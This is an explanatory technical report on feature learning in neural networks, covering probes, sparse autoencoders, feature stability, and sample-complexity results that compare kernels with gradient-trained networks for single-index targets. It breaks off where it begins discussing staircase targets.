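# How much data neural networks need to learn features, and when interpretability tools can treat those features as stable

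## What does it mean to learn a feature, and what would make it stable?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples. For each input, every layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. The length of this list, N, is the layer's width. A language model works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and has one activation per token at each layer. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers often take activations from this stream.

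Engineers don't assign meanings to these numbers, so interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what they represent. They usually explain them in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, which is a fixed mixture of the N numbers such as "the first plus the second". A network learns the features its task requires if it is trained on enough suitable data. Otherwise it learns none, or relies on other features. This report covers how much data is enough and when the tools that locate features can treat them as stable. Most of these tools rely on a feature still being present, with the same meaning, the next time someone looks for it.

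### One word, three uses

Researchers use the word "feature" for several different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes neurons (single positions in the list), directions and parts of circuits among them, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that the word can also mean either something inside the network, such as a direction, or the thing it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. The distinction is useful here because the content can stay the same while the vehicle changes.

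In learning theory, a feature is a hidden direction in the task, and it exists whether or not any network has learned it. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, write the target as f(x) = g(Lx), where x is a list of d input numbers, L projects x onto a few directions, and g is some function of the projection. This is called a single-index model if there is one direction and a multi-index model if there are several. Learning the feature means estimating L from data. In probing, a feature is a property that a simple classifier can recover from the network's activations. In work with sparse autoencoders, it is a direction in a learned dictionary.

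A toy network shows how these can differ. Its inputs are the words "tree", "dog" and "cat", with or without a capital letter, encoded as three yes-or-no numbers: x₁ for "dog", x₂ for "cat" and x₃ for a capital. The task is to say whether the word names a pet. The answer depends only on x₁ + x₂, so the hidden direction is (1, 1, 0). Suppose one layer computes h = (2x₁, 2x₂, x₃) after training. Then "dog" gives (2, 0, 0) and "Cat" gives (0, 2, 1).

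### Probes and steering

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b,

where w is a list of N weights, b is a constant, and w·h means multiplying matching entries and adding up. A positive score counts as "yes". Researchers fit w and b to labelled activations and leave the network itself alone. In the toy network, w = (1, 1, 0) with b = −1 gives +1 for every pet and −1 for every tree. But w = (0, 0, 1) with b = −0.5 detects capitals just as perfectly, and the task does not depend on capitals at all.

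When a probe succeeds, it shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a layer can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer draws on. When a probe fails, the information may be missing, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

Steering is a test of use. The researcher adds a direction v to the activation while the model runs,

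h̃ = h + αv,

with α setting the strength, and watches the output. The direction can be a probe's w, or the difference between the mean activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. Adding (0, 0, 1) to the toy activation for "dog" gives exactly the activation for "Dog", and if the answer "pet" does not budge, the capital-letter direction is readable but idle. In chat models, researchers have built such a direction from requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers, and moving activations along it strongly changes how the model treats requests. Barez and colleagues make this kind of causal influence part of their definition of a feature, which is a stricter standard than a probe alone can meet. Even then, a direction that works for steering need not be the only place where the model represents the concept.

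### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for feature directions without labels, whereas a probe needs someone to name the property first. SAEs are based on the idea that an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by some amount, and that a layer can hold more directions than it has neurons if only a few are active at once. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls the direction the feature vector and the amount the feature activation, which is helpful because people use "feature" for both. The sum is an approximation, and some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces that no single direction captures.

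The SAE is a second, small network, trained on the first one's activations. It works in two stages:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a code z, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code is longer than the activation (four to eight times is standard in a language model's middle layers), but most of its entries are zero, hence "sparse". The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary element, a direction, and the matching entry of z is the amount of it. Training minimises

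‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, and the other penalizes the total size of the code. λ weights the penalty relative to the reconstruction loss. Designers usually fix the length of every column at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the codes and lengthen the columns to match, which lowers the penalty without making the codes sparser. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of the code, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

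Researchers then label each element by looking at the inputs that activate it. The elements are distinct from individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024. It compared a random set of elements with their best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

In the toy network, the activation for "dog" is (2, 0, 0). An SAE dictionary with a "dog" element and a "cat" element reconstructs it with a single code entry of 2. A dictionary with a "pet" element, (1, 1, 0)/√2, and a "dog rather than cat" element, (1, −1, 0)/√2, needs two entries of √2, or 2.83 in total. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so training favors the first dictionary, which has the lower sparsity penalty. The SAE therefore has no element for "pet", even though "pet" is the one direction the task depends on and a probe detects it without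 error.

With room for five elements, "Dog" can have its own element, (2, 0, 1)/√5, and a single entry of 2.24 then replaces two entries that add up to 3. The "capital" element is no longer active on "Dog" and "Cat", only on "Tree".

| Word | Activation h | Pet probe | Capital probe | Active elements, dictionary of three | Active elements, dictionary of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | −0.5 | none | none |
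| Tree | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | +0.5 | capital | capital |
| dog | (2, 0, 0) | +1 | −0.5 | dog | dog |
| Dog | (2, 0, 1) | +1 | +0.5 | dog, capital | Dog |
| cat | (0, 2, 0) | +1 | −0.5 | cat | cat |
| Cat | (0, 2, 1) | +1 | +0.5 | cat, capital | Cat |

This happens in real models and is called feature absorption. In Barez and colleagues' example, an element for "starts with S" fails to activate on "short" because a more specific element for that word has absorbed part of its direction. A linear probe can still detect the initial S.

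### When a change counts as learning

Theorists have a precise definition of feature learning, but it doesn't identify the features, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) observes. The definition uses the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), where the gradients are with respect to the weights. Roughly, K measures how much a training step on x changes the output on x′. By this definition, a network learns features if K changes substantially during training (the rich regime) and does not if K stays near its starting value (the lazy regime).

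A network's internal representation can change a lot without becoming more useful. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones, which leave nothing general to learn. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the change in the kernel did not distinguish the two cases. On an artificial task it did at first, but a simple rescaling of the network's output removed the difference and left the error on new data largely unchanged. They therefore measure usefulness separately, as the error of the fixed-kernel counterpart minus the error of the trained network. For questions about data, the definition of feature learning that matters is a change in the internal representation that makes task-relevant properties easier to use.

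### Counting examples and counting steps

Sample complexity is the number of training examples, n, that a method needs to reach a stated level of performance or feature recovery. For example, one method in Bruna and Hsu's survey estimates a single hidden direction by multiplying each input by its output and averaging over the examples. If the inputs are standard Gaussian noise and the output tends to rise (or fall) along the hidden direction, the relative squared error is about d/n, up to a constant, where d is the number of values in each input. When d is 1,000, the error is about as large as the signal with 1,000 examples, and the relative squared error falls to about one per cent with 100,000.

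*Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses two levels of recovery to describe how well a feature has been learned. Weak recovery means the overlap (the cosine of the angle) between the learned and true directions does not shrink to zero as the problem grows. For comparison, a random guess in 1,000 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.03. Strong recovery means the error shrinks to zero, apart from a possible flip of sign.

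Examples are also different from training steps. One-pass stochastic gradient descent uses each example once, so n examples allow n steps, or n/B steps in batches of B. Full-batch training uses all n examples at every step, so n does not fix the number of steps. For one single-index target, Kovačević and colleagues prove that full-batch training achieves strong recovery with a number of examples proportional to d and a number of steps proportional to log d, which is about 7 for d = 1,000.

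Pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, has mostly taken close to one pass (epoch) through the data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention near-one-epoch training for Pythia, a public family of models with many saved checkpoints. Newer recipes stay close to one epoch, with exceptions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes including several copies of the best 5% of the data and one copy of the rest. Poolside trained its Laguna models on more than 30 trillion tokens and, for the smaller one, rephrased small high-quality datasets to reduce repetition, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). But the models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) went through about 570 billion distinct tokens four times in their first stage, for a total of 2.28 trillion.

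Repeating training data makes little difference at first. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that a token in a second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300. These values concern overall prediction error and may not hold for any one feature. If a feature appears 10 billion tokens into a one-pass run, we cannot tell from that run alone whether it needed that many distinct tokens or that much training.

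### Five assumptions about stability

Claims about a feature usually lean on some of the following.

1. The network has learned the feature by the checkpoint under study, a checkpoint being a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.
2. A repeated analysis finds it again, for instance when a second SAE starts from different random weights.
3. It survives further training.
4. It means the same in every context.
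5. Another network, trained separately, has it too.

Each can hold while another fails, as the toy network shows. Early in training, after only a few examples of cats, its layer might compute (2x₁, 0, x₃). "Cat" and "Tree" then have the same activation, so no probe can separate pets from trees. Capitals are still perfectly readable, and repeated analyses will agree on them, however many are run.

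Now suppose further training swaps the first two positions, so that h = (2x₂, 2x₁, x₃). A frozen probe for "pet", fitted before the change and not updated, still classifies every pet correctly. But a frozen probe for "dog", with w = (1, 0, 0) and b = −1, now classifies cats as dogs. The network still contains the information about dogs, and a refitted probe, trained again on the changed network, recovers it. This kind of change, in which the network encodes the same information differently, is called representational drift.

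A feature can fail in a new context even if the network's weights haven't changed. On a fast-food menu, "dog" means a sausage, but this layer only detects the word, so the pet probe still outputs +1. Features can also differ between networks that solve the task equally well. A network that computes x₁ + x₂ in a single neuron shares that feature with the original but has no separate directions for dogs and cats.

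Of these tests of stability, only repeated analysis can fail when the network hasn't changed. The dictionaries of three and of five elements describe the same activations, yet their "capital" elements are active on different words. Changing the random starting point can have a similar effect, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses to sort elements into stable and unstable ones. Whether this is a defect depends on whether a network has one true set of parts. If it does, two conflicting dictionaries cannot both be right. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is such a set, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. I find that persuasive for whole dictionaries, but it does not justify drawing conclusions from a single element. Inferring that a word has no capital because the "capital" element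 is at zero is correct with three elements but wrong with five.

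## How much data does learning features save over keeping them fixed?

A network can fit its training examples without learning any features. Its randomly initialized layers compute thousands of random functions of the input, and some combination of these may fit the data. For some targets, learning features greatly reduces the number of examples needed. If the target is a cubic function of one unknown direction in a 1,000-dimensional input, fixed features need on the order of a billion examples, while the best feature-learning methods need roughly a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. On ordinary images, learning features usually improves accuracy by a few percentage points, and for some kinds of network it reduces accuracy.

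### How a network becomes lazy

Write f(w, x) for the output of a network with weights w on input x, and w₀ for the initial weights. If training moves the weights only slightly, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) is a long list of numbers, one per weight. It depends on the input and on the random starting weights, but not on the training labels. The expansion is therefore a linear model on fixed features, and training only chooses how much of each one to use. If the initial output is zero and the loss is squared error, this is the same as kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum over the training examples:

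f̂(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ).

Here K is the neural tangent kernel from the previous section, held at its starting value. The labels affect only the weights a₁ to aₙ.

A network can fit its data while its weights hardly move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced this to the scale of the output. When the output is multiplied by a large number α, a small change in the weights is enough to produce any output the data require. They proved that if the output starts at zero, the weights move by an amount proportional to 1/α over a fixed training time.

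A network with two weights, u and v, shows the effect. Its output is α(uv − 1)x, where both weights start at 1 and vx serves as the feature. To fit the single example x = 1, y = 1, training has to reach uv = 1 + 1/α. With α = 1, v ends at about 1.41. With α = 100, it ends at about 1.005. Both networks fit the example perfectly, but the feature barely changes in the second.

Width can also make training lazy, depending on the parametrisation. Suppose a two-layer network adds up N neurons and divides by √N. If every neuron shifts by δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about N·δ/√N = √N·δ, so a shift of 1/√N (0.01 for 10,000 neurons) is enough to change the output by 1. If the network divides by N instead, the output changes by only δ, and the neurons have to move by about 1 however many there are. Infinite width therefore does not force laziness, and *Six Lectures on Linearized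 Neural Networks* (2023) also makes this point. Chizat and colleagues tried both versions on an artificial task with 100 inputs. As they added neurons, the error on new data grew under the 1/√N scaling but stayed close to zero under 1/N.

Large initial weights also push a network towards the lazy regime because they increase the scale of its output. For example, doubling every weight in a two-layer ReLU network without constant terms quadruples its output. A large learning rate has the opposite effect, and so does weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that either can break the match between a network and its kernel, even at large widths.

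### Why a fixed kernel needs about dᵐ examples

Suppose the inputs have no preferred direction, such as random points on a sphere in d dimensions, scaled so that each coordinate has variance 1. Suppose also that the kernel K doesn't change when both its inputs are rotated by the same rotation. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network has this property at any depth, given the usual independent Gaussian initial weights. Let the target be t³ − 3t, where t = u·x, x is the input and u is an unknown unit vector.

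The kernel method's prediction is a mixture of n functions, K(x, x₁) to K(x, xₙ). Since the labels affect only the mixture, these n functions are the same whatever u happens to be, and they span at most n dimensions. But turning u through every possible direction produces cubic functions that fill a space of

B = d(d − 1)(d + 4)/6

dimensions, which is about 167 million when d = 1,000. Neither the inputs nor the kernel favor one u over another. On average, then, the n functions can capture at most about n/B of the target's variance. A million examples capture at most 0.6% of it, and capturing most of it takes a number of examples comparable to B.

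The same count for degree m gives about dᵐ/m! dimensions. Theorists usually drop the constant 1/m! and write dᵐ, hence the figure of 10⁹ for a cubic. The count is the same even though the target depends on a single direction, because the kernel's fixed functions have to cover all directions at once.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved a result of this kind in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. With fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) examples, no method based on a rotation-invariant kernel can fit more than the degree-ℓ part of the target. For t³ − 3t, such a method does no better than a constant guess until n is close to d³. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) shows that adapting to the data is not always enough to avoid this bound, by extending it to a kernel method that uses the data to reweight the input directions, in a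 setting where the reweighting still treats all directions within the relevant subspace alike.

The −3t in the target removes the linear part of t³, which is 3t and accounts for about 60% of its variance. With plain t³, a kernel could learn that part from roughly d examples, so its error would drop early and then stay flat until n approached d³. A network that learns features would benefit more, because it could use the linear part to find u. Once its neurons had turned towards u, it would only have to fit a curve in one variable.

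*Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023) describes this difference in general terms. The amount of data a kernel method needs depends on the parts of the target that the kernel represents most weakly, while the amount needed to learn the feature depends on the parts the kernel represents most strongly. Feature learning therefore saves data when the strong parts reveal the structure of the weak ones.

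### What theorists have proved about trained networks

Ghorbani and colleagues also made an early comparison of kernels with a trained network, using a single neuron as the target. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on one neuron learns this target from about d log d examples, or 7,000 for d = 1,000, ignoring constant factors. A kernel's error stays above zero for any number of examples that grows as a fixed power of d, provided the neuron's activation function is not a polynomial. The comparison favors the network, which starts with exactly the right form and only has to find the direction.

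Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, dropped that advantage. They considered any polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions of a d-dimensional Gaussian input. They trained a two-layer ReLU network by taking one large step on the inner weights, then many steps on the output weights. The network needs about d²r + drᵖ examples, while a kernel method needs dᵖ. For a degree-4 polynomial of three directions with d = 1,000, the network needs about 3 million examples and the kernel method needs a trillion.

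The learned features can also be reused for a second task that depends on the same three directions. Only the output weights have to change, so the second task needs about rᵖ = 81 examples, up to constant factors, however large d is.

Their theorem requires the target's second derivatives, averaged over the inputs, to reveal all r directions. The cubic t³ − 3t fails this condition because its second derivative, 6t, averages to zero. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network can still learn the cubic, or any other fixed polynomial of one direction, from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, if training reuses its data. The "roughly a thousand" for the cubic comes from this result. No method can do much better, since u consists of d unknown numbers.

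In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the same rate for targets that depend on several directions. Their result requires a condition on the loss and the target that they expect most polynomials to meet. How much of this saving gradient descent achieves depends on the target and the training procedure, which the next section covers.

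All of these results assume inputs with no preferred direction, either Gaussian or uniform on a sphere, and most are for networks trained one layer at a time. Neither is typical in practice. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) removes the assumption about inputs for one family of yes-or-no targets. Each target consists of m conditions joined by "or", and each condition requires particular values of some inputs in its own block of m² inputs.

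Any fixed set of features that can express all these targets with a linear readout must contain at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c. A two-layer network can learn the targets under every input distribution, in time exponential in only m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The advantage of learned features therefore doesn't depend on a favorable input distribution. But Barzilai's bound applies to features and running time, not the number of examples, and even the network's guaranteed running time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs.

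### Kernels against networks on images

The gap between learned and fixed features is much smaller on real data than the theorems might suggest. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with α = 10⁷ to make them lazy. Accuracy on new images fell from 91.0% to 56.7% for the ResNet and from 89.7% to 61.7% for the VGG-11. Much of that drop came from slow training rather than from fixed features. The lazy networks classified only 55% and 61% of their own training images correctly, because the linearised problem is so badly conditioned that training makes little progress. Other methods with fixed features had reached 82% to 84% on the same dataset.

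Solving the kernel regression exactly avoids the slow training. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) did this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Their kernel came within 6% of the corresponding finite network on CIFAR-10. This gap is a more believable estimate of what feature learning adds here.

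In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, infinite-width kernels beat finite fully connected networks, even when the networks were trained with large learning rates and weight decay. The networks matched the kernels only when the researchers averaged the predictions of several networks, so random variation between training runs probably explains most of the difference. Convolutional networks that average over image positions beat their corresponding kernels, but better image preprocessing narrowed that gap to one or two percentage points.

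The benefit of learning features also depends on the size of the dataset. Göring and colleagues compared networks with their own kernels at a range of training-set sizes. On artificial targets with a few hidden directions, the network's error fell below the kernel's at around 1,000 examples and was soon orders of magnitude lower. On CIFAR-10, the two errors stayed close until about 10,000 images, so a comparison on 5,000 images would have shown almost no benefit from learning features.

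Why do kernels do so well on images? Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, suggest that images already vary most along the directions that matter for the label. In their model, the target depends on d₀ directions, and the inputs vary r times as much along these as along the others (this r is a ratio, not a number of directions). The kernel's cost then depends on an effective dimension,

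d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²),

instead of d. With d = 1,000, d₀ = 10 and r = 10, the effective dimension is 10, and a cubic target costs on the order of 1,000 examples instead of a billion. The data have done the network's work for it.

The researchers tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of clothing with 784 pixels each. On the original images, a two-layer network and several kernel methods had similar accuracy. They then added noise to the fine detail of both the training and the test images, which spreads the variation over more directions. The kernels' accuracy fell quickly, and the network's fell much less. This fits the explanation well, although real images surely have a more complicated structure than a few high-variance directions.

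### A lazy network has stable features

Chizat and colleagues also measured how much the neurons in their CIFAR-10 networks changed during training, using the share of ReLU neurons that were active on the same inputs before and after. In the lazy networks, this share averaged 100%. A probe fitted to one of these networks before training should therefore still work afterwards, and by that test the features are perfectly stable. They are stable because the network has learned none, so the probe relies on whatever image information the random initial weights preserve, which the training labels did not influence.

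A feature's stability between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned it. Researchers also need to check that the representation has become more useful for the task than it was at initialisation. Fine-tuning a pretrained network can also come close to lazy training, but the network may have learned those stable features during pretraining.

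## What decides how many examples gradient descent needs to find a hidden direction?

The number of examples depends on the shape of the target along the hidden direction and on how training uses the labels. When the input has d dimensions, one pass of ordinary training needs about d² examples to learn the cubic t³ − 3t, or a million when d is 1,000, but a network that reuses its data can learn it from about d examples.

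The standard setting is the single-index model, y = g(u·x), where x is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and u is a unit vector. The projection z = u·x is also standard Gaussian. Nearly all the theorems below assume Gaussian inputs, and a few cover inputs of independent ±1 values.

### The information exponent

Theorists describe the shape of g with Hermite polynomials. After the constant, the first four are

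He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

When z is Gaussian, these polynomials are uncorrelated, and any g with finite variance can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The information exponent k is the lowest degree in this sum, excluding the constant term. For example, z³ equals He₃ + 3He₁, so k = 1. The functions z² and |z| have k = 2, and z³ − 3z has k = 3. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) also lists ReLU, with k = 1, and z²e^(−z²), with k = 4.

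To see why the lowest degree matters, take a single neuron with unit weight vector w and output σ(w·x). Its overlap with the hidden direction is m = w·u. The average of the label times the output is

E[y σ(w·x)] = a₁c₁m + a₂c₂m² + a₃c₃m³ + …,

plus a constant, where cⱼ and aⱼ are the amounts of the j-th Hermite polynomial in g and in σ. With squared error, the neuron gets information about u only from this average, since the rest of the error does not involve the labels and u together. Every term below degree k is zero. While m is small, the pull towards u is therefore the derivative of the k-th term, which is proportional to m^(k−1).

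At a random start, m is about 1/√d. This is because the squared overlaps of w with d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a typical one is 1/d. With d = 1,000, the overlap is about 0.03, and the pull towards u has these rough sizes:

- 1 for k = 1
- 0.03 for k = 2
- 0.001 for k = 3
- 0.00003 for k = 4

### Why one pass needs about dᵏ⁻¹ examples

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-Statistical Tradeoff?*, compare this pull with the noise in the gradient. The gradient from one example is roughly yσ′(w·x)x. Its length is about √d, because x has d entries of typical size 1, and it points in an almost random direction. Averaging over n fresh examples reduces the noise to about √(d/n) and leaves the pull at d^(−(k−1)/2). The overlap between the averaged gradient and u is then about

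d^(−(k−1)/2) / √(d/n) = √(n/dᵏ).

A random vector already has an overlap of 1/√d, so the step improves on it only if √(n/dᵏ) is larger than 1/√d. This requires n to exceed d^(k−1).

This argument is heuristic, but the scaling has been proved. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020) introduced this analysis of one-pass training. Up to logarithmic factors, d^(k−1) examples are necessary and sufficient for k ≥ 3. For k = 1 and k = 2, the number is d, as *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) also notes.

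The k = 1 and k = 2 cases need relatively few examples, for different reasons. With k = 1, the pull is strong from the start, and the examples are used to estimate the d entries of u. With k = 2, the pull is proportional to the overlap, so the overlap grows by a constant factor with every d or so examples, and it takes about five doublings to get from 0.03 to nearly 1. With k = 3, the pull is proportional to the square of the overlap, so growth is very slow at first. At a constant step size, raising the overlap from 0.03 to 0.06 takes about as many examples as raising it from 0.06 to nearly 1.

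For the cubic in 1,000 dimensions, d² is a million examples. That is far fewer than the billion or so a fixed kernel needs, but still a thousand times the number of unknowns.

Training can use fewer examples without using the labels any differently. Near the start, gradient descent on the squared error uses the labels only through averages of the form E[yφ(x)], where φ is some function of the input. Theorists call these correlational queries. Methods restricted to them need about d^(k/2) examples, if k is at least 2 and they run in a reasonable time. One-pass training needs only about that many if the loss is smoothed by averaging it over a neighbourhood of the current weights, which makes the pull toward the hidden direction easier to distinguish from the noise. For the cubic, this means about 32,000 examples.

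### Changing the labels

The information exponent depends on how the labels are written down. Suppose that y = z³ − 3z, and replace each label by

T(y) = 1 if y > 2, −1 if y < −2, and 0 otherwise.

Since z³ − 3z − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)², the label exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2. Similarly, it is below −2 exactly when z is below −2. The new label never decreases as z increases, so its information exponent is 1, and the simple estimate described earlier, the average of each input times its label, now works. With the original labels, this average contains no signal because E[yz] = 0.

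The new label is nonzero for only 4.6% of the examples, and E[T(y)z] is about 0.108, so the estimate's squared error is about 3.9d/n times the squared signal. In 1,000 dimensions, 4,000 examples give an overlap of about 0.7 with u, and 100,000 give about 0.98. Ordinary one-pass training needs on the order of a million examples to get started.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent s as the smallest information exponent that transforming the labels can produce. Equivalently, s is the lowest degree for which knowing y changes the expected value of Heₛ(z). s is never larger than k. For a polynomial, s is 2 if the polynomial is even (unchanged when z becomes −z) and 1 otherwise, however high its degree.

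An even function cannot reach s = 1, because z and −z produce the same label and no transformation of the label can distinguish them. For z², a method can average y·xxᵀ over the examples and take the eigenvector of the resulting d × d matrix with the largest eigenvalue. This recovers u up to its sign from a number of examples proportional to d.

For some functions, such as z²e^(−z²), which has s = 4, no transformation of the label helps. A label of 0.2, for example, can come from |z| = 0.51, where z² − 1 is −0.74, or from |z| = 1.59, where it is +1.54. The smaller |z| is 2.08 times as likely, so the two cases cancel exactly. The same happens at every other label, so knowing y doesn't change the expected value of z² − 1, and the signal appears only at degree 4.

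### Why reusing examples helps

Nobody has to transform the labels by hand, because two gradient steps on the same example do something similar. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron whose weights start at zero. Keeping only the part of the gradient that contains the label, the first step with learning rate η gives

w = ησ′(0)y x.

The second step on the same example adds ηyσ′(w·x)x. Substituting the value of w gives

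ηyσ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖²y) x.

The squared length ‖x‖² is about d. If η is about 1/d, the expression inside the brackets is a moderate multiple of y. The second step then multiplies x by yσ′(cy), a nonlinear function of the label, where c is a constant. If the second step uses a fresh example x′ instead, x·x′ replaces ‖x‖² and is only about √d in size. The expression inside the brackets is then close to zero, so the new label enters the update almost unchanged.

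For the cubic, the useful part of this nonlinear function is y³. The average of yz is 0, but the average of y³z is 324, so cubing the label lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. In general, Lee and colleagues prove that some power of the label lowers the exponent of any polynomial to its generative exponent, and that their training method can use this power. This gives the rate of about d examples from the previous section. Their result also disproves a conjecture that gradient descent on the squared error could not do better than d^(k/2) examples, even with reused data.

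They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on the cubic in two ways. With one-pass training in batches of eight, the neurons did not clearly align with u, even with on the order of d² examples. With 16,384 full-batch steps on a fixed dataset, the error on new data was low once the number of examples was roughly proportional to d. The theorem covers a less ordinary procedure that trains the layers one after the other and uses specially chosen polynomial activation functions. The experiment suggests that the benefit of reusing examples doesn't depend on those choices.

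One-pass training is slow both because it uses each example only once and because squared error uses the raw labels. With absolute error and a network output still near zero, the gradient depends on the label y only through its sign. For the cubic, E[sign(y)z] is about −0.44, so this signal has information exponent 1 even on fresh examples. The exponent k is therefore a good guide to how hard the direction is to find with one-pass training on squared error, but not in general.

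### The limit for methods that use averages

The generative exponent s gives a more general limit. A statistical query returns the average of any chosen function φ(x, y) over the data, accurate to about 1/√n. Correlational queries are the special case φ(x, y) = yh(x). Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved that a method using a polynomial number of statistical queries needs at least about d^(s/2) examples. Since u has d unknown entries, the full bound is of order max(d, d^(s/2)).

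The proof compares many candidate directions, and two random candidates overlap by about 1/√d. Each candidate makes the data differ slightly from data whose labels are unrelated to the inputs, and the correlation between two such differences is about (1/√d)ˢ, or d^(−s/2). One query can therefore detect only a few candidates unless its squared error, 1/n, is below about d^(−s/2).

The same work gives an efficient algorithm that matches the bound, so the exponent can't be improved within this class of methods. Chen and colleagues later matched the bound, up to logarithmic factors, with a gradient method for a two-layer network. Their method transforms the labels and averages each gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of the weights, which cancels much of the noise. They tested it on z²e^(−z²) in 37 to 122 dimensions, and the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as the theory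 predicts for s = 4. The user has to know s beforehand to choose a suitable activation function.

The table applies these results to five targets, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target g(z) | k | s | One pass, squared error | Best correlational method | Best query method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | 1 | d | d | d |
| z² | 2 | 2 | d | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d^(3/2) | d |
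| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d² | d |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² | d² |

The query bound is a theorem about methods that use the data only through approximate averages, and it does not rest on any conjecture about which problems are hard for computers. Applying it to gradient descent, however, requires treating the random error of a finite sample like the worst-case error that the theorem allows. This step can fail. For example, researchers often took the correlational bound as a limit on training with squared error, but reusing examples beats it. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues also derive the rate d^(s/2) for low-degree polynomial methods, but extending that result to all efficient algorithms requires a conjecture.

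For some noiseless periodic targets, algorithms that search for exact integer relationships among the data run in polynomial time and need fewer examples than the query bound requires. They rely on exact algebraic structure, which label noise easily disrupts.

With unlimited computing time, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the exponents. Trying a fine grid of directions and keeping the best one needs only about d examples, but the grid is exponentially large. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2024) proves a similar result for a very wide two-layer network trained with random noise added to each gradient step. For Gaussian inputs with no preferred direction, the network needs about d examples whatever the exponents are, but the training time may be exponential in d. A small dataset therefore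 contains enough information to identify even a direction that gradient descent usually needs many examples to find, like the one in z²e^(−z²), and the extra examples make it possible to find that direction in a reasonable time.

### Staircases and leaps

When the target depends on several directions, the ones a network has already found can make the others easier to find. Compare two targets that both depend on three unknown coordinates out of d:

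x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃.

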